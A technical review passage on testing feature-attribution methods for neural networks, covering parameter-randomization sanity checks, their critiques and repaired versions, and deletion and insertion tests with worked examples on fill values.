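The theorem doesn't cover every failure in the study. The matrices for the rule with α = 2, β = 1 have negative entries, and the evidence that the rule converges is experimental. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so it isn't a product of matrices. For that method, Sixt and colleagues refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

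DeepLIFT also separates positive from negative relevance, but it lets each feed the other. In simplified form, its rule for positive relevance is

$$R^{+}_{\mathrm{below}}=M\odot\big((W^{+})^{T}R^{+}+(W^{-})^{T}R^{-}\big),$$

where W⁺ and W⁻ hold the positive and negative weights and M selects the inputs that rose relative to the reference. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, and a matching rule covers the opposite case. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged as well. That experiment is good evidence for their explanation, because it changes only the feature that the theory identifies as decisive.

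Sarpong and Commey make a common generalization when they link modified backpropagation rules to failure on sanity checks, using guided backpropagation as their example. The warning is fair for guided backpropagation and for the LRP rules that favour positive contributions, but DeepLIFT passes even though it also uses modified rules.

Many users combine rules, with LRP-epsilon for the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the maps from this composite method do change under randomization, but Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers mainly made coarse regions stronger or weaker, while the fine detail stayed the same. The composite didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

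For α = 1, β = 0, randomizing the last layer sometimes reverses the sign of the whole map. Signed Spearman correlation would then fall to -1, although only the colours have swapped. To avoid counting this as a real change, Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher SSIM. Signed comparison is still useful for gradient times input, where it reveals a dependence on the model that absolute values hide.

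Sixt and colleagues didn't test the gamma rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for vision transformers. Large values of γ bring it close to the α = 1, β = 0 rule and probably cause the same problem, but the study doesn't establish the value at which it begins. The study also covered only convolutional networks, so its results don't show whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP has this problem on transformers.

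*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) disputes how to interpret the failures. It criticizes earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new, and proposes that these maps represent the input information that went into a decision, not a score for each input. It also notes that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. A map that doesn't depend on the later layers may well be useful for this, for example by showing that the network picks up a watermark, but it still can't show which pixels favour "cat" over "dog".

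### SHAP-style methods have had only a light test

In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) ran a randomization test on several SHAP-style methods. The paper presents h-Shap, which divides an image into quarters, computes their Shapley values exactly, and repeats the process inside the quarters that matter. They used a small convolutional network that detects whether a picture of coloured shapes contains a cross, and randomized all of its weights at once.

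Teneggi and colleagues report that all six methods in the test pass, because their maps degrade completely with a random model. The six are GradientExplainer and DeepExplainer (the SHAP software's versions of Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP), PartitionExplainer (which works through a hierarchy of image regions), LIME (which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input), Grad-CAM and h-Shap itself.

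This evidence is weak because it rests on example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores, on one small network. Randomizing all the weights at once also changes the early layers, so the result doesn't show whether a map depends on the later layers. Guided backpropagation might pass this test, since its maps visibly change when the early filters do.

GradientExplainer passes, whereas Adebayo and colleagues found that bird outlines persisted with integrated gradients. The choice of reference inputs may explain the difference. With a single black reference, every black pixel in the input scores zero whatever the weights. References drawn from other images differ from the input in many places, including its background, so a random network produces nonzero scores over much more of the map.

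This test did not include Kernel SHAP. In theory, randomizing the model should change Kernel SHAP's scores, because they add up to the difference between two of the model's outputs, and if that difference changes, at least some scores must change too. But with a black reference, the black pixels of an MNIST digit would again score zero, so the absolute rank correlation could still be close to 0.98. On photographs, the superpixel boundaries come from the image, so they stay the same when the model is randomized. A fair test would therefore compare the superpixels' signed scores and ignore how similar the pictures look.

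### Object detectors

Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and name the object, so a map can explain either the name or one of the box's coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) repeated the randomization tests on three detectors: Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0. They tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. For the parameter test they used 15 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

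Padmanabhan and colleagues measured SSIM and scored the maps by eye on six features, such as whether the random model's map looks like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible total is 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

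The paper contains a simpler explanation for guided backpropagation's score of 7 on EfficientDet-D0. That detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the plain gradient. The score therefore doesn't contradict the method's failure elsewhere. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produce a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and SSIM stays high because the checkerboards look alike even when the pattern has moved.

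The paper is also inconsistent about which methods pass. According to the results section, every method passes the parameter test, but several captions say Faster R-CNN fails it, and the conclusion describes the SSD maps as insensitive to random weights. The conclusion also says that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the parameter and the label test, but the label test used a different detector, a version of SSD trained on images of marine debris with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. All the methods produced different maps after this training, although for some objects only the intensity and texture changed.

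Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend testing each combination of model and method separately. The EfficientDet-D0 case supports this better than their scores do, because methods with the same name can perform different computations on different networks.

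## Checking whether a randomization score can be trusted

A randomization score depends on the attribution method and on the experimenter's choices about how to prepare the maps, compare them and randomize the network. Changing one of those choices can turn a fail into a pass, or make a noisy method score better than a more informative one.

### Signs and shared zeros

The first dispute was about integrated gradients. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the group's main study, reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that integrated gradients must score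 as zero whatever the weights are. Sundararajan and Taly helped invent integrated gradients, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their argument is easy to check.

Sundararajan and Taly measured how much the shared black pixels of MNIST images inflate the correlation. They generated pairs of unrelated positive vectors with 784 entries, the size of an MNIST image, and set more and more positions to zero in both. The Spearman correlation was already above 0.8 when half the positions were zero. They then repeated cascading randomization on 50 MNIST images and compared the scores in three ways.

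| Scores compared | Spearman correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

The middle value doesn't fall to zero because both maps are still multiplied by the image, so a bright pixel tends to get a large score in both. Multiplying images by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424. So a result of about 0.4 on this measure means the map has changed as much as it can.

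Adebayo and colleagues included signed correlations in their main study, and these also fell to about zero. The remaining dispute is about the displayed maps, which often show absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. They also point out that rescaling each map for display hides a second change. The scores of integrated gradients add up to a difference between two outputs, and this sum approaches zero as the network becomes random. Sundararajan and Taly agree that visualization needs more work, and they don't claim to have shown that integrated gradients is trustworthy.

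### The input multiplier in images and text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, tested integrated gradients without its multiplier, x - x′. On an Inception network, the SSIM between the trained and the randomized model's maps fell to almost half. DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients also responded clearly to randomization without the multiplier. Guided backpropagation has no such multiplier, so its failure on the randomization test has a different cause.

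Integrated gradients passes the randomization test more clearly without the multiplier, but its scores then no longer add up to the change in output, so it is a different method from the one most people use. In the example f = ReLU(2a - b) with reference 0, integrated gradients returns (4, -1) with the multiplier, which adds up to the output of 3, and (2, -1) without it, which adds up to 1.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT on film reviews. BERT represents each token by a long list of numbers, and they summed the attribution scores over this list to get one score per token. After randomization, the median similarity was close to zero with and without the multiplier. This is probably because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's own pattern.

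They conclude that verdicts on images don't carry over to text. But part of this contrast comes from the similarity measures, because the main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also computed Spearman correlations, which fell to about zero for both images and text.

The same experiments suggest that the distribution of the random weights matters. Kokhlikyan and colleagues drew weights from the Xavier distribution, which adapts to the size of each layer, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used a fixed standard deviation of 0.01. With the Xavier weights, the infidelity of integrated gradients on Inception rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million partway through the cascade. Infidelity measures the error in using attribution scores to predict how the output changes when the input changes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suspect that random weights make the network's function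 so rough that the usual number of integration steps no longer gives an accurate integral. If so, the test partly compares a good map with a badly computed one. Infidelity also grows with the square of the output's scale, so larger outputs may explain some of the rise.

### A conflict with occlusion

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a different problem. Methods that do badly when the model is randomized can do well when the image is damaged instead. They used three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. For each attribution map, they found the 30 patches with the highest average scores and replaced them one by one with the same patches from a blurred copy of the image. If the map is good, the probability of the class should fall quickly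 as the patches are replaced.

Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this occlusion test, but scored worse than those three methods under cascading randomization.

At least four of the six authors (Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek) also wrote the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, and the occlusion test is a variant of one the same group developed. This doesn't affect the proofs below, which anyone can check, but an independent repetition of the experiment would be stronger evidence.

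Randomization and occlusion tests can disagree. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that marks that object will score well under occlusion even if it would look the same for any other class. Occlusion also has weaknesses, such as its dependence on the fill value. The disagreement shows that a randomization score can't replace an occlusion score, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

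### Why noise gets a good score

Binder and colleagues' first explanation concerns the similarity measure. SSIM compares two maps patch by patch. For one patch, with A and B as the scores in the two maps, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{C_1+2m_Am_B}{C_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\cdot\frac{C_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

Here m is the mean score in the patch, v is the variance and cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be high at the same pixels. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009.

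In a randomization test, a low SSIM counts as good. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and variances and a covariance that is not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero. This minimum is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

The bound holds because the first fraction never exceeds 1 in absolute value (2|m_Am_B| is at most m_A² + m_B²), and the second is smallest at cov = 0, where it equals the bound. Two maps of independent noise have zero expected covariance. If their standard deviation within a patch is 0.2, the bound is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, so maps that contain no information get an almost perfect score.

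Spearman correlation has the same property, since two unrelated rankings have an expected correlation of zero. Binder and colleagues also tried mean squared error, after scaling each map so that its average squared score was 1. With this scaling, two independent maps with mean zero have an expected error of 2. The gradient and integrated gradients came close to this value.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so a gradient map may score well because it follows the model closely, because it is noisy, or both. The similarity score can't distinguish these causes. A useful control would be to compare the trained model's maps for two slightly different copies of the same image. If these maps are already dissimilar, a low similarity after randomization is little evidence that the method follows the model closely.

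The theorem doesn't rescue methods that fail, but it does undermine rankings in which the method with the lowest similarity comes first.

Binder and colleagues found a related problem in how maps are scaled before comparison. The original test divided scores by the largest value, which is unstable in a noisy map because it depends on a single pixel. For normally distributed noise, the largest value also grows with the number of pixels. Dividing by the square root of the average squared score is more stable, and zero still means "no contribution".

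### What survives when the top layers are random

In cascading randomization, the lower layers keep their trained weights until late in the test. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x,\theta_R)=g(\phi(x),\theta_R),$$

where φ is the part that is still trained and g is the part with random weights θ_R. If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, nothing built on φ can respond to it either. A faithful attribution method should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

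They illustrated this on VGG-16 by keeping the trained weights up to layer 12 and randomizing the later layers with five different seeds. The LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course, while the lake surface and the grass stayed unimportant.

Skip connections preserve even more. In a residual network, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, so randomizing a block's weights leaves the copy intact. Near the randomized block, the output is roughly A(x; θ_R) + B(x), where only A depends on the random weights. An additive method will then give a map with a part for B that stays the same. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer in the last stage of ResNet-34 and found that the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP maps barely changed, which was correct because the model had barely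 changed. This example applies directly to single-layer randomization. In a cascade, the output layer is random from the first step, so the class scores no longer match the original ones, although the skip connections still carry the old activations upward.

Their third argument applies to any ReLU network and concerns strongly active inputs to a unit. Let X_L be a set of large activations and X_S a set of small ones, with every member of X_L at least K times as large as every member of X_S. Give all of them random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero. The question is how often the small activations contribute more to the unit in total than the large ones. If the total contribution of the large set is positive, the probability is at most

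$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}.$$

This is the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero. If K = 4 and the two sets are equal in size, then γ = 1, the arctangent of 4 is about 1.326, and the result is 0.078.

The theorem in the paper's main text gives the tail as the exact probability that the large set's total is positive and the small set's total is at least as big. The proof in the supplement instead supports the tail as an upper bound on the probability that the small set's total is at least as big, given that the large set's total is positive. The large set's total is positive in half of all draws, so the probability that both conditions hold is at most 0.039. For an unsigned map, the sign of the totals doesn't matter, and the probability that the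 small set has the larger total in absolute value is at most 0.156.

The bound weakens when there are many small activations. With ten small activations for every large one and K = 4, it rises from 0.078 to 0.21. In trained networks, K is often much larger. Binder and colleagues compared the top 5% to 15% of activations in each layer with the weakest 10% to 50%, averaged over 1,000 images, and found rather low probabilities. In some ResNet-50 layers, the probability was almost zero because most of the weaker activations were close to zero.

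The theorem covers a single unit, and the evidence for whole networks comes from example maps. To get from activations to attributions, Binder and colleagues also need the attribution method to give larger scores to inputs with larger positive contributions. They prove that gradient times input, Shapley values and an alpha-beta form of LRP do this. The plain gradient doesn't, because it leaves out the activation.

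These arguments explain why a faithful map may keep some of its structure after randomization, but they can't explain every failure. Guided backpropagation and some LRP rules also did badly when Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes of the same trained network. No weights changed in that test, so activations that survive randomization can't fully explain the result.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. In the milder abstract of the version published at the CVPR conference (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023), they warn against overinterpreting the test as a primary criterion. They suggest improving the test by ignoring the pixels to which the lower layers don't respond and excluding whatever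 passes through skip connections. Both changes depend on the architecture, so there would no longer be one test for all networks.

### Coarse maps and superpixels

Grad-CAM's maps can stay similar after randomization for a different reason. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, randomized a ResNet-50 from the top down and compared maps for 1,000 ImageNet images. Grad-CAM's maps stayed more similar to the originals than gradient maps did. The researchers attributed this to Grad-CAM enlarging its small grid to the size of the image. A version of their own method that also uses a coarse grid had the same problem.

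The SSIM formula shows how large this effect can be. If a patch has a mean of 0.4 in one map and 0.6 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both, its SSIM is about 0.76 even with zero covariance. The first factor is 0.92 and the second is 0.82. Because the constant C₂ is much larger than the variances, differences in pattern have little effect on the score.

However, Khakzar and colleagues used Spearman correlation, and resolution alone can't fully explain their result. Two unrelated rankings have an expected correlation of zero, whether they cover 49 grid cells or 50,176 pixels. Individual results vary more on the coarse grid, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 instead of 0.004, but this variation should average out over 1,000 images. The maps are probably also correlated for other reasons, such as strong activations that remain after the top layers are randomized, or a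 tendency to highlight the centre of the picture.

Superpixels cause a similar problem for Kernel SHAP and LIME. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied cascading randomization to 565 images and measured both the Spearman correlation of absolute scores and the correlation between edge histograms. On VGG-16 and on a vision transformer, the edge correlation for both methods stayed at about 0.86 while the Spearman correlation was low. The edges are the superpixel boundaries, so the edge correlation makes Kernel SHAP look insensitive to the model even though its ranking of the patches changes.

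In an opposite case from the same experiment, the output of the fully randomized ResNet-50 no longer depended on the superpixels, so both methods returned a constant map. A correlation with a constant map is undefined, and the paper sets it to 0, the best possible score. This is reasonable here, since a constant map correctly shows that no patch matters, but the 0 is a convention rather than a computed correlation.

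### The choice of task

The digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and a random network probably will too. Similar maps from the two networks may then both be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this confounds the original randomization test, and that ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree because many of its photographs show one centred object.

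They put the argument in causal terms. The task determines which images the experimenter uses and also what the trained model has learned, so the effect of the model on the map can't be measured without taking the task into account. For an image x, they define the effect as

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big]\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where S is the attribution map, M_t is a model trained on task t and M′ is a random model. The original test corresponds to using only the natural task. Yona and Greenfeld add tasks for which a trained model should need different evidence from a random one:

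- They cut off the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They paired small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the picture that belonged to the first group of classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

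In all these cases, the gradient and guided backpropagation both gave maps that differed clearly from those of a random model, so guided backpropagation passes the modified test. For the espresso and the baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps covered only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of the network before fine-tuning covered both pictures.

The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores. The modified test is also easier to pass, because a clear difference on one of the tasks is enough. The comparison uses a completely random network, so guided backpropagation can pass by responding only to the early filters.

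The results from the networks for shapes and digits are harder to dismiss, since both networks are trained and both receive the same image. Their maps show that guided backpropagation can reveal what a network has learned to detect. This is still compatible with Sixt and colleagues' result, which concerns two classes in the same network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, with suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to distinguish between the existing methods, but they don't claim that guided backpropagation is a good method.

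### Repaired versions of the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two replacements for the parameter randomization test (MPRT). *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes them in more detail. Two of the four authors, Weber and Lapuschkin, also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues, and the new tests respond to its main points.

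Smooth MPRT tries to remove noise from the maps before comparing them. It adds random noise to the image N times, computes a map for each copy with the trained and the randomized model, and compares the two averages:

$$q_{\mathrm{smooth}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\right).$$

Here e_i and ê_i are the maps of the trained and the randomized model for copy i, and ρ is a similarity measure such as SSIM. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50, beyond which scores changed little. They randomize the network from the bottom up so that no trained early features remain to shape the later maps.

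They compared seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet pictures. Smoothing strongly raised the SSIM after randomization for the gradient and SmoothGrad, which made both look clearly worse. The scores for guided backpropagation and LRP-z⁺ (the rule with α = 1, β = 0) hardly changed. The largest difference between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. This drop supports the argument about noise, but about nine tenths of the gap remained, which suggests that noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

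Smooth MPRT also measures something different from ordinary MPRT. Running it on the signed gradient amounts to running ordinary MPRT on SmoothGrad, so a poor result doesn't show how the unsmoothed gradient map behaves.

Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It sorts the attribution scores into B bins, takes p_i as the fraction in bin i, and calculates the entropy

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\log p_i .$$

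Entropy is low if most pixels fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The test score is the relative rise in entropy from the trained model to a fully random one:

$$q_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

Suppose a trained model's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If the random model's map has its pixels spread evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.386 and the test score is 3.26. Hedström and colleagues expect a positive score from a faithful method, because a random model should produce a less informative map.

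They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. No method's maps reached the entropy of a random map, even when the whole network was random, and none followed the entropy of the model's output. They conclude that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms. The original test's clear ranking, with gradients well ahead of guided backpropagation, therefore doesn't generally hold in this version.

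An entropy score can also mislead, because it ignores where the pixels are. If a trained model's map highlights a dog and a random model's map highlights an equally large piece of sky, the two histograms can be identical, giving a score of 0 even though the map has changed completely. If the trained model's map is noisy, its entropy is already high and can rise only a little after randomization.

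Randomizing the layers starting with the earliest, or all at once, also makes the test less powerful than the original, because neither approach can reveal that a method such as guided backpropagation ignores the later layers.

### How researchers have used the test since

The criticism has only partly changed practice. *P-TAME* (2025) reports a sharp fall in SSIM on ResNet-50 and counts it as a pass, without controlling for noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the shortcomings of top-down randomization and uses the test as a complementary diagnostic, randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16.

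*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) comes closer to the pass-or-fail use that Binder and colleagues recommend. It randomizes all parameters and compares masks for 100 ImageNet images. The correlation is 0.28, the cosine similarity is 0.36, and the overlap between selected regions is 0.04. All three values support a pass, but they would give very different impressions if used to rank methods.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows how much the order of randomization can matter. The paper tests a method for explaining the distance between two inputs, using a picture of a bee and one of a fly. Randomizing only the fourth layer listed left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map. At the same layer, the correlation was 0.02 in the top-down cascade and -0.18 in the bottom-up one. These results come from a single pair of pictures, but the method could appear to pass or fail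 the test if a study reported only one of the three numbers.

The repaired tests can also mislead. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original and both repaired tests to Grad-CAM and to CRAFT, which explains predictions through recurring visual concepts. The paper treats a lower score as better on all three tests, but a faithful method should score above zero on Efficient MPRT. Grad-CAM's values were zero or very small throughout. The paper attributes this to noise in gradient-based methods and calls the tests unsuited to Grad-CAM.

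Noise is an unlikely cause, since Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and Khakzar and colleagues found them too similar after randomization. The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM is another possible cause. If random weights make all the totals negative, the ReLU sets the whole map to zero, and the similarity score then depends on how the software handles constant maps.

*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, combines Efficient MPRT with a test called Random Logit. Random Logit does not change the trained network. It measures the SSIM between the map for the labelled class and the map for another class. Activations that survive partial randomization therefore can't affect the comparison, and the test directly measures class sensitivity, which guided backpropagation lacks. But because the test uses SSIM, a noisy method can still get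 a good score.

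## Running deletion and insertion tests

Randomization tests check whether a map depends on the model, but a map that does can still rank the pixels badly. Deletion and insertion tests check the ranking. If the model relies on the highest-scoring pixels, replacing them should make its output fall quickly, and restoring them to an empty image should make it rise quickly.

### The procedure

A deletion test works as follows:

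1. Sort the pixels from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Choose a fill value and a step size, the number of pixels to replace at a time.
3. Replace the first batch of pixels with the fill value, run the model on the altered image, and record its output for the class being explained.
4. Continue with the next batch until the whole image consists of fill.
5. Plot the outputs against the fraction of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve (AUC).

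If $y_0$ is the output for the intact image and $y_n$ the output after the last of n steps, the usual formula for the area is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac1n\left(\frac{y_0}{2}+y_1+\dots+y_{n-1}+\frac{y_n}{2}\right).$$

A low deletion AUC is good. An insertion test starts from an image that contains only the fill and puts the original pixels back in the same order, so a high AUC is good. Researchers average each AUC over many images.

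Keeping or dropping the signs of the scores can change the result. The earlier example was ReLU(2a - b) at a = 2 and b = 1, with an ignored input c. Ranking by signed score gave the order a, c, b, and ranking by absolute score gave a, b, c. With a fill value of 0, the deletion outputs are 3, 0, 0, 0 for both orders. The insertion outputs are 0, 4, 4, 3 for the signed order and 0, 4, 3, 3 for the absolute order, which give areas of 3.17 and 2.83. The signed order has the larger insertion area because it adds b, the evidence against the class, last.

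Deletion and insertion tests also need a rule for ordering pixels with equal scores. Grad-CAM's final ReLU can set large parts of a map to exactly zero, and without a rule, the order of those pixels depends on the software.

A small step size is expensive. Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image singly takes 50,176 runs of the model, while removing 224 at a time takes 224 runs. The coarser curve is usually accurate enough. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, give a bound for an area estimated from n randomly chosen points on the curve. For outputs between 0 and 1 and an image of d pixels, the probability of an error larger than t is at most

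$$2\exp\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{1-(n-1)/d}\right).$$

With 200 randomly chosen points, the chance that the estimated area is off by more than 0.1 is at most 3.6%. Evenly spaced points are more accurate if the curve only falls, because the error is then at most about 1/200.

The choice of output matters more. Some papers record the logit and others the probability after the softmax. Suppose a two-class model gives logits of 10 and 0. If removing some pixels halves the first logit to 5, the probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. A further fall from 2 to 0 takes the probability from 0.88 to 0.5. Probability curves therefore mostly reflect the steps at which the model is close to changing its prediction, while logit curves give equal weight to equal drops in the logit.

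### Pixel flipping, region perturbation and the two orders

The test has several older names. Bach and colleagues introduced pixel flipping in the same 2015 paper as LRP. It changes single pixels, for example from black to white in a picture of a digit, and records how the output falls. Region perturbation replaces small squares instead, usually with random noise, and ranks each square by the total of its pixel scores. Its usual score is the area over the perturbation curve,

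$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(y_0-y_k\big),$$

where L is the number of squares replaced. This is the original output minus the average height of the curve, so a high value is good.

Both tests normally remove the most relevant features first (MoRF). Removing the least relevant first (LeRF) reverses the goal, so the output should stay high for as long as possible. An insertion test is a LeRF test run backwards. Inserting the top 30% of the pixels produces the same image as removing the bottom 70%, if the insertion and LeRF tests use the same fill value.

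Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion AUC in 2018 together with RISE, an attribution method. RISE hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel is visible. They filled in missing pixels with zeros for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion, and many later papers do the same.

On a linear model, insertion and deletion AUC carry the same information if both tests use the same fill value. At each step, the insertion image keeps the features ranked so far, and the deletion image keeps the rest. The model's outputs for these two images add up to its output for the original image plus its output for an image made entirely of fill, so a higher insertion AUC means an equally lower deletion AUC. Møller and colleagues state a similar identity for any model, but their formula for the deletion curve removes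 the lowest-scored pixels first. In the standard test on a nonlinear network, the two AUCs can disagree, as they do for ReLU(2a - b).

### An example in which the fill value decides the winner

Take the linear model

$$f(a,b)=2a+4b$$

at a = 1 and b = 0.6, where the output is 4.4. Let 0 be black, 1 white and 0.5 grey. Gradient times input gives (2, 2.4) and ranks b first. Integrated gradients with a grey reference input gives 2·(1 - 0.5) = 1 for a and 4·(0.6 - 0.5) = 0.4 for b, so it ranks a first.

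| Method | First removed | Outputs, black fill | AUC | Outputs, grey fill | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | b | 4.4, 2.0, 0 | 2.10 | 4.4, 4.0, 3.0 | 3.85 |
| Integrated gradients, grey reference | a | 4.4, 2.4, 0 | 2.30 | 4.4, 3.4, 3.0 | 3.55 |

Gradient times input has the lower area, and so scores better, with black fill, while integrated gradients scores better with grey fill. Neither map contains an error. Input b contributes more than a relative to black but less relative to grey, because b's value of 0.6 is already close to grey.

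The same thing happens in any linear model. Replacing feature i with a fill value $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i-r_i),$$

whatever else has been replaced. A reduction made early lowers every later point on the curve, so the area is smallest when the largest reductions come first. But this expression is also the integrated-gradients score with $r$ as the reference input. On a linear model, integrated gradients therefore always gets the best possible deletion score when its reference matches the fill value. Gradient times input wins under black fill because it is the same method with a black reference.

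### Eleven fill values on ImageNet

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for the same effect in real networks. They computed more than 20,000 attribution maps for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet and scored them with up to 11 fill values:

- single colours: zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the dataset, and the mean colour of the image itself
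- random noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the removed pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small neighbourhood
- the image with the strengths or the positions of its spatial frequencies scrambled

On ResNet-50, the deletion ranking of the methods depended strongly on the fill value, while the insertion ranking was much more stable. On the vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on ResNet-50.

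Insertion's stability may not be a strength. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion favours whichever method gets the network back to familiar-looking input soonest, and that this hardly depends on the fill value. They measured how unusual each altered image was by the distance between its activations inside the network and those of the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion area came from images far from anything in the training data, while most of the deletion area came from images that were still fairly normal.

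Part of this contrast follows from how the area under each curve accumulates. With a good map, a deletion curve starts high, when the image is nearly complete, and soon falls, while an insertion curve rises early and stays high when most of the image is still fill. Rankings also depend only on the differences in area between methods, and unusual images may account for a different share of those differences than of the total area. The measurements are therefore good evidence that insertion tests a network on unusual images, but weaker evidence that its rankings are wrong.

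Picard and colleagues also analysed linear models to show that the problem doesn't depend on deep networks. With zero fill (the black fill in the example above), they prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference, RISE and occlusion, which masks one region at a time, all give the best order.

In their second proposition, they claim that adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the removed pixels makes the plain gradient and SmoothGrad optimal instead. The proof has the direction wrong. Such noise averages +0.5, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. In the example, the gradient is (2, 4) and ranks b first, which gives average outputs of 4.4, 6.4 and 7.4. Starting with a gives a lower curve of 4.4, 5.4 and 7.4, so the gradient's order is the worst possible one. It is still true that the best order depends only on the weights and not on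 the pixel values, so the methods that are optimal under zero fill are generally not optimal here.

These experiments replace a pixel with uniform noise rather than adding noise to it. For a linear model, this gives the same average output as filling the pixel with grey at 0.5, which again favours integrated gradients with a grey reference.

### A fill value made for the model

Picard and colleagues want a fill value to remove the information in the pixels it replaces, measured by how far the logits fall, and to keep the altered image close to the training data. None of the existing fill values did well on both. Those that removed the most information also produced the images least like the training data. The network also classified most images made entirely of fill with high confidence, so a deletion curve may not end near zero.

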